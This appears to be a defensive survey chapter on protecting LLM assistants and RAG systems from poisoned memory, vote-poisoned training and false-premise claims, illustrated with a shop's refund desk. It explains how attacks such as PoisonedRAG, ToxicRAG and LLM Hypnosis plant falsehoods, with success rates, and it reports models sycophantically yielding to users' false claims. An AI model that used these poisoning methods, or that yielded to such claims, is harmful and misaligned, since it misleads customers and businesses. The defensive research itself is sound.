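When users share a store, each approval also counts as an endorsement of that exact item for that tool, and each identity can endorse it only once. After enough endorsements, later users can rely on the item without checking it. A rejection freezes the process and sends the item to a panel of later users who need it. In the paper's main settings, the panel has 31 members, 20 acceptances clear the item, and 12 rejections remove it.

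Suppose an item needs *N* endorsements and an attacker controls *f* identities. If every honest reviewer has at least a probability *q* of catching a false item, the chance that it gets through without a rejection is at most:

(1 − q)^(N − f)

With *N* = 10, *f* = 3 and *q* = 0.9, the attack succeeds only if all seven honest reviewers miss the falsehood, a chance of one in ten million. With eight fake identities, the chance rises to one in a hundred, and with ten the attacker doesn't need any honest endorsements. The full formula adds the risk that a panel wrongly clears the item. Under the paper's example settings, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.896% per attempt, or about one in 112.

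The value of *q* has to hold even after earlier reviewers have missed the falsehood, which is a demanding assumption. Ten clerks who consult the same outdated policy page will all make the same mistake. Simulations by Jiang and colleagues confirm that shared errors raise the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and groups of users. Their machine-checked proofs do not cover shared stores, for which they rely on written proofs and simulations.

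On a benchmark of attacks that plant something in memory and trigger it later, no attack succeeded against PerMIT when a language model made the gate's decisions. The four models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded. With ordinary retrieval memory and no defence, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 80% for Kimi-K2.5.

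In another experiment, communities of up to 90 agents built shared stores for telephone-support tasks. None of the 12 planted injections received enough endorsements to be promoted. This is weak evidence that the endorsement requirement would keep out a plausible false fact, such as a 90-day refund period, because only 12 entries were tested and the paper describes them as direct injections. The researchers acknowledge that shared memory can still contain inaccurate or invented knowledge.

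### Votes that change a model for everyone

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Training a model on users' votes seems safer because users cannot write the answers they vote on. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user limited to prompts and votes could still change what a model tells everyone else. A simulated attacker got the model to include a false claim in some of its answers, then voted for those answers. The researchers trained the model on a mix of these votes and ordinary feedback.

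Most of the experiments trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of which came from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a routine test before release could easily miss the attack.

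The attack was much weaker when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. On invented animals and news, the model went back to its original answers even after training on 2,000 poisoned examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. The exception was insecure programming, where 200 poisoned examples led the model to include a security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions, perhaps because it could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make that pattern more likely.

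Limiting users to votes offers real protection. When the researchers instead put false answers directly into the training data, again as 200 of 2,000 examples, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93% of its open-ended answers. But the protection is incomplete, and a team that relies on it should know which kinds of question it covers.

The training method also seems to matter. The main results came from KTO, which trains on separate good and bad ratings. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the main result, although it looks much smaller. They did not test a commercial service, whose developer might filter suspicious votes before training.

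### Limiting each user's influence on training

The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the data. One hundred poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false news in 73% of multiple-choice answers. A rule that limited each user to 1% of the training data would therefore allow this attack. A fixed limit of five votes per user would force the attacker to use 20 accounts.

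A gentler method gives each of a user's votes less weight as the user casts more. If each of *n* votes counts for 1/√n, 100 votes have a combined weight of 10. But an attacker who spreads them across 100 accounts gets the full weight of 100, so both methods, like reputation scores, depend on making new accounts hard to create. They also reduce the influence of honest customers who rate many answers carefully. Applying the limit to each topic separately would affect those customers less, because someone who rates 50 answers about different products would keep the full weight of all 50 votes, while someone who votes for the same refund claim 50 times would still be limited.

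The shop can also filter out votes that provide little evidence. If a user writes "refunds run for 90 days" in a prompt and then votes for an answer that repeats it, the vote shows only that the user approves of their own sentence. When a user votes for an answer that contradicts the policy page, the shop can leave the vote out of the training data and send it to a clerk as a possible correction. If the customer is right about the December extension, the clerk can then update the page.

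These measures follow from how the attack works, but Hillel and colleagues did not test them, and an attacker who knew the limits could spread votes across accounts and topics. Before putting each retrained model into service, the shop should therefore ask it a fixed set of questions about the shop's policies. The set should include both multiple-choice and open questions because the attack affected the two types so differently.

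## Constraining the answer with trusted knowledge

Controls on storage keep a false refund period out of later conversations, but the customer can still type "90 days" into the current one. The shop can counter this by giving the assistant the correct figure alongside the claim and limiting how far its answer may depart from that figure. The figure comes from a trusted knowledge base, which for the shop would hold the refund policy, delivery terms and current announcements.

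### From the store to the answer

Suppose a customer writes on day 60 that the refund period is 90 days and asks for her money back. The system could handle the message like this:

1. Software separates the question, which is whether this order still qualifies for a refund, from the customer's claim about the period.
2. It searches the trusted store for the refund period on shoes and leaves "90 days" out of the search.
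3. It retrieves the policy page, along with the page's owner, its approval date and the purchases it applies to. If no page covers the order, the system passes the customer to a clerk.
4. It puts the page and the customer's message into the context and labels each with its origin.
5. The model replies that the policy gives 30 days, and asks whether the customer has a notice with a longer period.
6. The refund software checks the order date and the policy for itself before it pays anything.

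In step 2, a chatbot may build its search around the user's mistake. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on 100 news questions that each contained a false premise. Models often took the premise as fact and looked for material consistent with it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting false premises, accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. A search for "90-day refund" could similarly turn up the December extension and miss the ordinary policy.

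### When the customer and the store disagree

When the context contains both figures, the model has to choose between them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested conflicts of this kind on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used exam questions that the models could answer, with the user backing one wrong option and an outside source backing another. When a model changed its answer, it sided more often with a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy than with the user. Models also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better.

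That is encouraging for a shop that labels its policy page clearly. *Whose Facts Win?* also found that models favor statements with a named source over those without one. They rank government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media.

But customers can attribute a false claim to a trusted source. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. A customer who writes "your website shows 90 days" may therefore persuade a model almost as well as the website itself would.

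Smaller models can abandon trusted evidence under pressure. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) gave 19 open models 770 statements from US climate assessments and asked them to pick the confidence level that the assessments' experts had assigned to each. Given only the statement, Mistral-7B matched the experts 52.9% of the time. When the user claimed that leading scientists disagreed with the correct level, the figure dropped to 4.3%.

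Adding the evidence behind the statement raised Mistral-7B's score under the same pressure to 38.1%, and also adding the experts' explanation of their confidence raised it to 58.6%. That explanation uses the same standard terms as the answer options, so it comes close to stating the answer, yet the model still got about four in ten wrong. A policy page that says "30 days" is simpler evidence, but including it in the context doesn't guarantee that a small model will follow it.

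The shop can constrain the model more tightly, at the price of some flexibility. From weakest to strongest, the options are:

| Constraint | What applies it | How "90 days" can still reach the customer |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to prefer the store | The model, if it follows the prompt | The model gives way to the customer |
| Weighting sources by credibility | Training, or software that adjusts the model's attention | A label is wrong, or the claim sits outside the labelled passages |
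| Restricting output to facts in the store | Software that blocks all other words | The model picks a real fact that doesn't apply to this order |
| Answering only when the store covers the question | Software that withholds other answers | The store is wrong, or the system misjudges what it covers |

### Instructions with worked examples

The simplest constraint is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to follow the policy page. In *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) tested a more structured prompt, with a few worked examples that list the relevant passages by number and pick out the reliable ones before giving an answer. The model imitates this procedure on the new question without extra training.

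They tried it on 18 models, using 100 questions from each of two sets and ten reference passages per question. The last passage was corrupt. In one attack it contained planted instructions, and in the other it contained false facts. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

| Question set and prompt | No attack | Planted instructions | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, ordinary prompt | 60% | 3% | 49% |
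| Natural Questions, defensive examples | 63% | 50% | 58% |
| RealTime QA, ordinary prompt | 66% | 10% | 39% |
| RealTime QA, defensive examples | 69% | 52% | 55% |

The fall from 60% to 3% highlighted in the paper's abstract was for prompt injection attacks. False facts were much less effective against GPT-4o, so the method had less room to help. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate for false facts was 9% with the ordinary prompt and 10% with the defensive examples. On RealTime QA, which asks about news, the rate fell from 47% to 30%. Across all the models and both datasets, the method raised accuracy under false facts by an average of 12 percentage points.

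The prompt defines a reliable passage as one that most of the others support. That works when one passage in ten is false, but if six help articles repeated "90 days" from old chats, the single policy page would count as unreliable. The shop could rewrite the examples so that the policy page always counts as reliable. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and it would still depend on the model following the examples while a customer argues with it.

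### Training a model to use credibility labels

A prompt can also label each document, but this works only if the model uses the labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that models of the time made limited use of such labels, so they trained models on labelled documents, a method they call Credibility-aware Generation.

To build the training data, the researchers used a retrieval program to score documents by their relevance to a question and label them high, medium or low. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B to produce such explanations.

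One test used a news quiz with four options per question. Three quarters of the articles supplied were fakes, which the researchers labelled as low in credibility. The share of correct answers was:

| Model | No labels, no training | Labels, no training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

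The models had learned from relevance labels but could use labels based on source reliability. A shop could plausibly train a model on general data and then apply it to its own policy pages.

The labels account for only part of the gain, however. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B on the same material without labels or explanations, and it scored 32.9%. More than half of Llama-2-7B's improvement therefore came from training unrelated to credibility. Guessing would score about 25%, so the untrained models may also have lost marks by not answering in the expected format.

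A trained model also depends on accurate labels. When Pan and colleagues replaced the retrieval program's labels with perfect ones on three sets of general questions, the trained Llama-2-7B gained an average of 14.4 percentage points. If the shop's software labels a customer's article "high", training will make the assistant more likely to repeat the article's claims.

Newer models may need this training less. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 already responded to a source's stated accuracy without special training on labels.

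### Reducing attention to doubtful documents

*CrAM*, or Credibility-aware Attention Modification (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adjusts a language model's attention while the model writes, again without retraining it. The model contains many attention heads, small components that determine how much each piece of the context influences the next step. Each head divides its attention over the context into shares that add up to one, and CrAM reduces the shares that go to documents with low credibility scores.

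It first rescales the scores of the retrieved documents so that they run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Text outside the documents gets a fixed value of 1. CrAM multiplies each share of attention by the matching value, then scales the results so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose one attention head gives 20% of its attention to the customer's message, 20% to the policy page, 20% to an old support ticket and 40% to an article that a customer wrote. The page has a credibility score of 9, the ticket 5 and the article 1, which are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each document's share by its rescaled score leaves the page with 20%, the ticket with 10% and the article with 0%, while the message keeps its 20%. Scaling these shares up to total 100% gives 40% each to the message and the page, 20% to the ticket and nothing to the article.

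CrAM makes this change only in the heads that matter most for repeating falsehoods. To find them, the researchers gave the model a false document and measured how much the probability of the false answer fell when they cut one head's attention to that document. The heads with the largest average drop over 100 questions were candidates for adjustment. Llama3-8B answered 64.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly with only the chosen heads adjusted, compared with 51.5% with all heads adjusted.

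The main TriviaQA results combined four retrieved passages with one false passage:

| Model | No false passage | False passage, no defence | CrAM, perfect scores | Discarding low-scored passages, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 52.9% | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama2-13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 59.9% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 64.4% | 57.7% | 62.2% |

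With perfect credibility scores, CrAM undid nearly all the damage. With scores from GPT-3.5, it still did well, but so did simply discarding low-scoring passages. CrAM beat discarding by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across the study's two question sets. An organization that already has credibility scores would get most of the benefit from discarding, which also works with commercial models whose attention users cannot adjust. GPT-3.5 also wrote the false passages it scored, so its scores might be better or worse on passages written by others.

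The rescaling always gives the lowest-scored document a 0, even if it is nearly as credible as the best one. If two documents score 9 and 8, the adjusted heads would give no attention to the second, which could be the December announcement.

CrAM also adjusts only retrieved documents, so the 90-day claim in the customer's message would keep its full influence unless the shop's software removed it from the message and treated it as a separate document with a low score. Deng and colleagues did not test this.

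### Restricting the words a model can choose

Restricted decoding can make it impossible for a model to output a false figure, while weighting only makes this less likely. Decoding is the step in which a model uses its probabilities to choose the next token. During this step, software can remove every token that would lead to a statement outside the store.

This requires the store to hold its facts in a strict form. A knowledge graph records each fact as two items and the relation between them. The shop's graph might contain:

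- July purchase → covered by → standard policy
- standard policy → refund period → 30 days
- December purchase → covered by → winter extension
- winter extension → refund period → 90 days

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) converts paths like these into a trie, a tree in which each branch is one permitted sequence of tokens. Suppose the model has written "standard policy → refund period →" and, after processing the customer's message, gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "30" a probability of 0.2. The only branch from this point leads to "30", so the software rules out every other token and the model has to write "30 days".

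The restriction guarantees that the path exists in the graph, but the path may not apply to the order. A model swayed by the customer could start from "December purchase" and follow two genuine facts to "90 days", although she bought the shoes in July. The shop can prevent this by looking up the purchase date in its own records and removing the December branch before the model starts.

The model also needs some freedom to write a normal reply. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) restricts the model only while it is writing a fact from the graph and lets it write freely the rest of the time. The model could therefore write "30 days" under restriction and then agree to 90 in the next sentence. To prevent this, the shop could use fixed wording for the part of the reply that makes a promise.

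Building the trie takes time, so *Graph-constrained Reasoning* describes preparing it in advance, building it for each question, or saving versions for the most common questions. Those would surely include questions about refunds, so the shop would have to rebuild the saved version as soon as its policy changed. Otherwise, the software would force the assistant to give the old refund period.

### Answering only when the store covers the question

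The strictest rule lets the assistant answer a policy question only if the trusted knowledge store contains the answer. Otherwise, the assistant tells the customer that it can't find the answer and refers them to a clerk. This stops it from filling gaps with what it learned in training or what the customer last told it.

The system still has to judge whether a page covers the question. A page about refund periods is worded much like "The clerk promised me 90 days, so can I have a refund?", but it doesn't show what the clerk promised. If the system assumes that a page covers the question because the wording is similar, it will confidently answer a different question.

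A model can also be too cautious. In the tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, the more cautious model declined to rule on about half of the claims even when it had the right evidence. A refund desk that sent as many questions to clerks would be safe from false claims but would save the shop little work. The rule should also apply only to subjects on which the shop is the authority, which excludes complaints about fit.

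### Composable Trust

These methods constrain what the assistant writes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, combines a measured defence of the text with a proven limit on actions. The design gives each input a level of integrity, which depends on the channel through which it arrived and never on its wording. In the main version, the levels from highest to lowest are:

1. The operator's instructions
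2. The user's request
3. Retrieved documents
4. Material from the web and other tools

A program outside the model, called the monitor, enforces the levels and chooses the task from the highest-level instruction. As in Louck's system, combining inputs never raises trust, so a summary that draws on both the policy page and a web post counts as web material. The monitor allows an action, such as a refund, only if the inputs that control it meet a set level.

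Shkolnikov checked these rules across 8,729 combinations of inputs and found no violation. A further argument extends the result to chains of any length. Together they prove that untrusted input can neither change the task nor authorise an action, even if the model is completely fooled. The proof assumes that the software labels the channels correctly and that nobody tampers with the monitor or the program that carries out actions.

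It does not cover what the model writes, so the system uses two softer measures for that. The model first rewrites each lower-level input to remove commands and keep the facts. The system then wraps each input in a tagged block and tells the model which blocks take priority over others. In one example, a web page about the Sydney Opera House mentions guided tours and also contains a planted command. The final answer leaves out the command and attributes the information about tours to "a web source".

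Shkolnikov measured these softer measures on an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model:

| Test | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted planted instructions | 27% | 94% |
| Followed the higher-level source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Resisted planted false facts | 67% | 82% |
| Attributed a relevant web fact to its source | 0% | 92% |

Quality on clean tasks fell slightly, from 77% to 73%. Against attackers who adapted to the system, resistance to planted instructions fell to 87% in the worst case. The improvement on false facts is uncertain because the test was too small to show a statistically significant difference from the unprotected model.

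The gap between instructions and facts follows from the design. In Shkolnikov's words, resisting injection governs whether an untrusted source can act, "not what it can say". Removing commands therefore leaves the 90-day claim in place. If a higher-level document gives 30 days, the system can use the ranking to resolve the conflict, as it did in all 40 test cases. If no document covers the point, there is nothing to rank the claim against, and the system can at best attribute it to whoever made it.

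The main version ranks the user's request above retrieved documents, so the shop would have to treat customers as outsiders, as with Louck's system. Shkolnikov describes another version that would suit a refund desk much better because it separates the operator's data from the user's and ranks it above both the user's requests and any text the user pastes in. The proof still holds with these new levels, but the reported percentages no longer apply because the prompts would need to be retuned and retested.

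### When the store is wrong

Every method here assumes that the knowledge store is more reliable than the user. If nobody has added the December extension to the refund page, a stronger constraint makes it harder for the assistant to give the right answer. An assistant with a mild instruction to prefer the page might still accept the announcement that a customer received by email. Under restricted decoding, it could not write "90 days" as the refund period, because the graph would not contain that fact.

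Penalising old pages is a poor remedy. Pan and colleagues labelled documents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) by relevance, then subtracted a level for each full period since publication. Even with six months, the longest period they used, a refund policy that the shop approved a year ago would fall from 3 to 1, the same level as a stranger's post from this morning, even if the policy were still in force. Age matters for news, but a policy stays valid until the shop replaces it. The shop would do better to record when each page takes effect, when it expires and who must review it. It should not announce the extension until the knowledge store contains the new rule.

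An incomplete page causes subtler errors. If it gives a 30-day period without saying whether that starts at purchase or delivery, the model has to guess or accept the customer's version. Adding caveats doesn't necessarily help. Koneru and colleagues found that models in the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families yielded more to users when given passages about gaps in the research. A vague line such as "exceptions may apply" could similarly help a persistent customer sway the model, so the page should list the exceptions.

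Trusted pages can also contradict each other. For example, the refund page might give 30 days while a product page edited by a returns clerk gives 60. Ranking the sources resolves this only if the shop has decided which page governs refunds. Otherwise, the system should refer the question to staff and hold the payment.

Making the model more stubborn in general may also make it resist reliable sources. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5's rate rose to only 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. Prompts designed to reduce deference to users also made models less willing to follow reliable sources. An instruction never to accept a customer's version could therefore make the assistant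 less willing to use a corrected policy page.

The shop can instead keep basing payments on its trusted knowledge store, and check whether the store is right when a customer contradicts it. If she mentions an emailed announcement, software can search the shop's own record of sent messages, which is safer than relying on text she pastes into the chat. If the announcement is there, a clerk can approve the refund and correct the page. If it isn't, the assistant can give her the page's figure and approval date, and keep her request open while a clerk looks into it. The shop should use the date of her first message to decide whether she met the deadline, so that she doesn't lose the refund because the check was slow.

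If several customers report the same missing extension, that is a useful sign that the page is out of date. But one person could send all the reports from different accounts, so the reports should flag the page for a clerk without changing it.

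## Limiting how far any one source can change the answer

A store of trusted documents works when the shop is the authority on a subject. But if a customer asks whether a boot keeps water out in practice, the best evidence may be reviews and old support chats, which the shop did not write and cannot fully vet. Other defences are therefore designed for cases where some retrieved passages will be false, and they try to prevent a few such passages from determining the answer.

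### PoisonedRAG and single-passage attacks

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that researchers usually use to test these defences. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few poisoned passages to the document store. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the rest of the store.

The researchers attacked 100 questions from each of three public question sets. The system searched stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages and retrieved the five passages most similar to each question. After the researchers added five poisoned passages per question, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 93% and 92% of the questions in the three sets. Across all eight models, which are now old, the attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

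Poisoned passages can change the answer even in a store of millions, because the model receives only the passages the search returns. On the first question set, Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, so the model received little or no evidence for the right answer. When the system retrieved more than five passages, genuine ones entered the context and the attack succeeded less often. Among simple defences, rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, and removing duplicate passages had no effect.

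Later attacks need only one passage per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned passages outnumber correct ones in the search results, and introduces a single-passage alternative. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests another, which presents the false answer as an update to an older answer. This is hard for the shop to detect, because a genuine policy change reads the same way.

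On four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the ToxicRAG passage succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS MARCO. However, the tests used small samples of the stores. The Natural Questions sample held at most 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, so the poisoned passage seldom competed with many relevant ones. The attack might do worse in a full store. Lu and colleagues did not test it against any defence.

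### Reading each passage alone

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Suppose the shop's help store mixes staff articles with saved chats, and a search for the refund period returns five passages. Three give 30 days, and two planted ones give 90.

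In ordinary RAG, the model reads all five together, and a planted passage can make it discount the others by calling them out of date. RobustRAG handles them like this:

1. The software asks the model the same question five times, with a different passage each time.
2. The model answers "30 days" three times and "90 days" twice.
3. The software counts the answers, and "30 days" wins by three votes to two.

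A poisoned passage can still control the answer that the model draws from it, but it doesn't affect how the model reads the other four, and that answer counts as only one vote however persuasive the passage is.

Counting votes is easy when the model chooses from a list of options, but harder with free text, where "30 days" and "you have a month" mean much the same thing. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to combine written answers.

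The first extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those whose count of answers containing them reaches a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages. A threshold of three keeps "30" and removes "90". The threshold has to suit the expected attack. With five answers, the researchers' settings for short answers, which they used with ten passages, would give a threshold of only one, so both figures would be kept.

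The second method works while the model is writing. For each passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.9 for each of the three genuine passages, the total for "30" is at least 2.7. The two poisoned passages can add at most 2 to the total for "90", and the genuine passages at most 0.3, so "90" can reach only 2.3.

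### What a certificate promises

For a given question, RobustRAG can certify that the answer will stay right as long as the number of poisoned passages in the search results is within a stated limit. This form of proof, called certified robustness, holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker adapts to the defense.

For a simple vote, the condition is:

votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up > number of poisoned passages

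The left side counts only votes from genuine passages. In the refund example, the lead is three and the limit is two, so the answer is certified. If one staff article didn't mention the period and the model answered "I don't know" from it, the lead would drop to two. The attacker could then force a tie, so the answer wouldn't be certified, although it might still be correct.

Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with ten passages, of which at most one was poisoned. They certified 71% of multiple-choice questions from RealTime QA, the set of news questions. When the model had to write short answers, they certified 38% of questions on RealTime QA and 26% on Natural Questions using the keyword method.

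The system did much better than that against a real attack. When the researchers ran PoisonedRAG on RealTime QA with one poisoned passage, the keyword method answered 72% of questions correctly and cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. The attack failed on many questions for which the researchers could not rule out that a better attack would succeed.

Computing a certificate also requires knowing the right answer and which passages are genuine, so the shop could use it to measure its system on test questions but not to guarantee a live answer. The certificate provides no guarantee once the attacker exceeds the limit. With five of the ten passages poisoned, certified accuracy fell to zero.

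Most importantly for the refund desk, the certificate covers retrieved passages but not the customer's own message. RobustRAG includes the user's question in every call. If the customer writes "since refunds run for 90 days, can I return these?", that claim is in all five calls and could sway all five votes. The shop would have to separate the claim from the question before making the calls.

### Finding a consistent majority

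RobustRAG treats every passage equally, and combining keywords loses detail from long answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, keep whole passages and also use their rank in the search results:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, and the software drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and flags contradictions.
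3. The software finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model reads the passages in that set together and writes the final answer.

In this version, rank only breaks ties. If two passages give 30 days and two give 90, the answer comes from the pair that includes the top-ranked policy page. But if three saved chats give 90 days and two staff pages give 30, the answer is 90 days, even when the policy page ranks first.

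Checking every possible set is quick for 20 passages but soon becomes impractical, because each extra passage doubles the work. For larger collections, the researchers draw small random samples in which more reliable passages appear more often, get an answer from each sample, and look for the largest consistent set of answers.

This version gives rank more influence. Suppose the policy page has a weight of 0.6 and four forged passages have 0.1 each. If each sample is two draws, 36% of samples will contain only the policy page, 16% only forged passages, and 48% both. The outcome depends largely on which source the model follows when a sample contains both.

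The guarantee for the basic version depends on how accurate the contradiction checker is. If the checker never errs and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the chosen set contains exactly the genuine passages. If the checker sometimes errs, the theorem requires that at most one fifth of the passages be poisoned. The chance of selecting a poisoned passage then approaches zero as the number of passages grows, provided the checker's errors are independent and rare enough.

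That last condition is demanding. The checker's rate of false contradictions between genuine answers must be below:

μ / m

Here *m* is the number of genuine passages and μ is a constant below one half. With 8 genuine passages, the rate must be under 6.25%, and with 80, under 0.625%. More passages strengthen the guarantee but make its condition harder to meet. The checker used in the paper scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on one with deliberately hard examples. Those scores give little reason to expect an error rate below 1%, though they don't directly measure false contradictions.

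ReliabilityRAG performed better in tests than its theorem alone would suggest. With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, it answered 66.0% of Natural Questions correctly without an attack, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RAG and 60.4% for RobustRAG. With one corrupted passage, it scored 59.6% when that passage ranked first and 65.4% when it ranked last, while ordinary RAG scored 31.2% and 41.0%. Its biographies scored 80.1 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG. The attacks in these tests used prompt injection, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts.

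### Geometric consensus

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares passages by their effect on a model's internal state. A separate, openly available model reads the question alone and then with each passage. The software records how the model's internal numbers change and subtracts the average change across passages, which mostly reflects their shared topic. What remains should be similar for genuine passages and different for poisoned ones.

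The software finds the centre of the group using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. The figures 30, 30, 30, 90 and 90 have a mean of 54 and a median of 30. If the attacker changed both 90s to 9,000, the mean would rise to 3,618, but the median would still be 30. The software then discards passages that lie far from the centre and from their nearest neighbours, and gives the answering model no more than half of the original passages (rounded up).

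Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every poisoned passage if the poisoned passages are in the minority and their remainders lie far enough from those of the genuine ones. They acknowledge that not every false passage will stand apart in this way. The shop could not check the condition without already knowing which passages were false, so the guarantee is harder to rely on than RobustRAG's, which depends only on how many passages are false.

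The researchers compared several defences using PoisonedRAG with one poisoned passage in ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) were:

| Defence | Natural Questions, clean | Natural Questions, ASR | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, ASR | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% | 86% | 32% |
| CrAM | 75% | 29% | 76% | 38% | 84% | 25% |
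| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% | 79% | 6% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% | 72% | 5% |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but when there was no attack, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points and Mistral-7B's by no more than five. CrAM, which reduces the model's attention to doubtful documents, was far less effective here than the two methods that look for a majority.

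TrustRAG, another defence in the comparison, also draws on what the model learned in training. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, its accuracy was 81% without an attack, and its attack success rate was 9%. That is a better balance of accuracy and resistance to attack for common knowledge, but it would probably not carry over to facts the model is unlikely to have learned, such as a small shop's refund period.

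Attackers who knew how RAGSentinel worked did only slightly better, for example raising their success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to 11%. But they could not run their passages through the separate model. The default model is public, so a real attacker who guessed that it was being used could test passages in advance. The researchers say defending against an attacker with that access remains an open problem.

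### Extra calls and scattered facts

Reading passages separately takes more computation. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG was 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary RAG with ten passages. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each call read only one passage. Quan and colleagues measured a larger gap on Natural Questions, where RobustRAG took 3.15 seconds per question, compared with 0.99 for RAGSentinel and 0.49 for ordinary RAG.

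A more serious drawback arises when the answer is spread across several passages. Suppose a customer asks on day 60 about returning shoes bought in December. According to one page, December purchases fall under the winter extension, and according to another, the extension lasts 90 days. Neither page answers the question alone. A system that reads them separately may get "I don't know" from both, plus a definite "30 days" from the standard refund page.

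HotpotQA contains questions of this kind, and on them RobustRAG reduced Mistral-7B's clean accuracy from 73% to 57%. ReliabilityRAG might have the same problem, because before it looks for a consistent set of passages, it drops any that cannot answer the question on their own.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones, such as which policy covers the order and how long that policy lasts. RobustRAG can also process passages in small groups. On RealTime QA, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in Mistral-7B's clean accuracy. But they also lowered the number of answers the researchers could certify, because one poisoned passage then corrupts its whole group's vote.

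### When the majority is wrong

Any majority method fails if only one source is correct. Suppose the shop extends its refund period to 60 days and updates the policy page, but leaves nine help articles that still say 30. The old figure wins by nine votes to one, even though nobody has attacked the system. The shop should therefore use voting only for subjects such as fit or durability, where it has many first-hand reports but no authoritative source.

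These defenses can also fail if the attacker plants enough passages. Most of the results above assume one poisoned passage in ten, a much weaker attack than the original PoisonedRAG test, where poisoned passages filled nearly all five places. RAGSentinel kept the attack success rate below 14% with up to two poisoned passages in ten. With four, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, although the poisoned passages were still a minority. If an attacker fills all ten places, as in the attack by Pathak and Sharma, the defense has no genuine passages to use.

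Retrieving more passages helps only if the document store contains more genuine passages on the same subject. A small shop may have only two or three, so an attacker could outnumber them with a few forgeries.

The shop could make this harder by using Louck's rule that sources with a common origin count as one. If one customer claims in ten saved chats that a boot is waterproof, those chats would then count as one source, though an attacker with ten accounts would still count as ten. Asking several models to read the same passages would not help, because it adds no new evidence.

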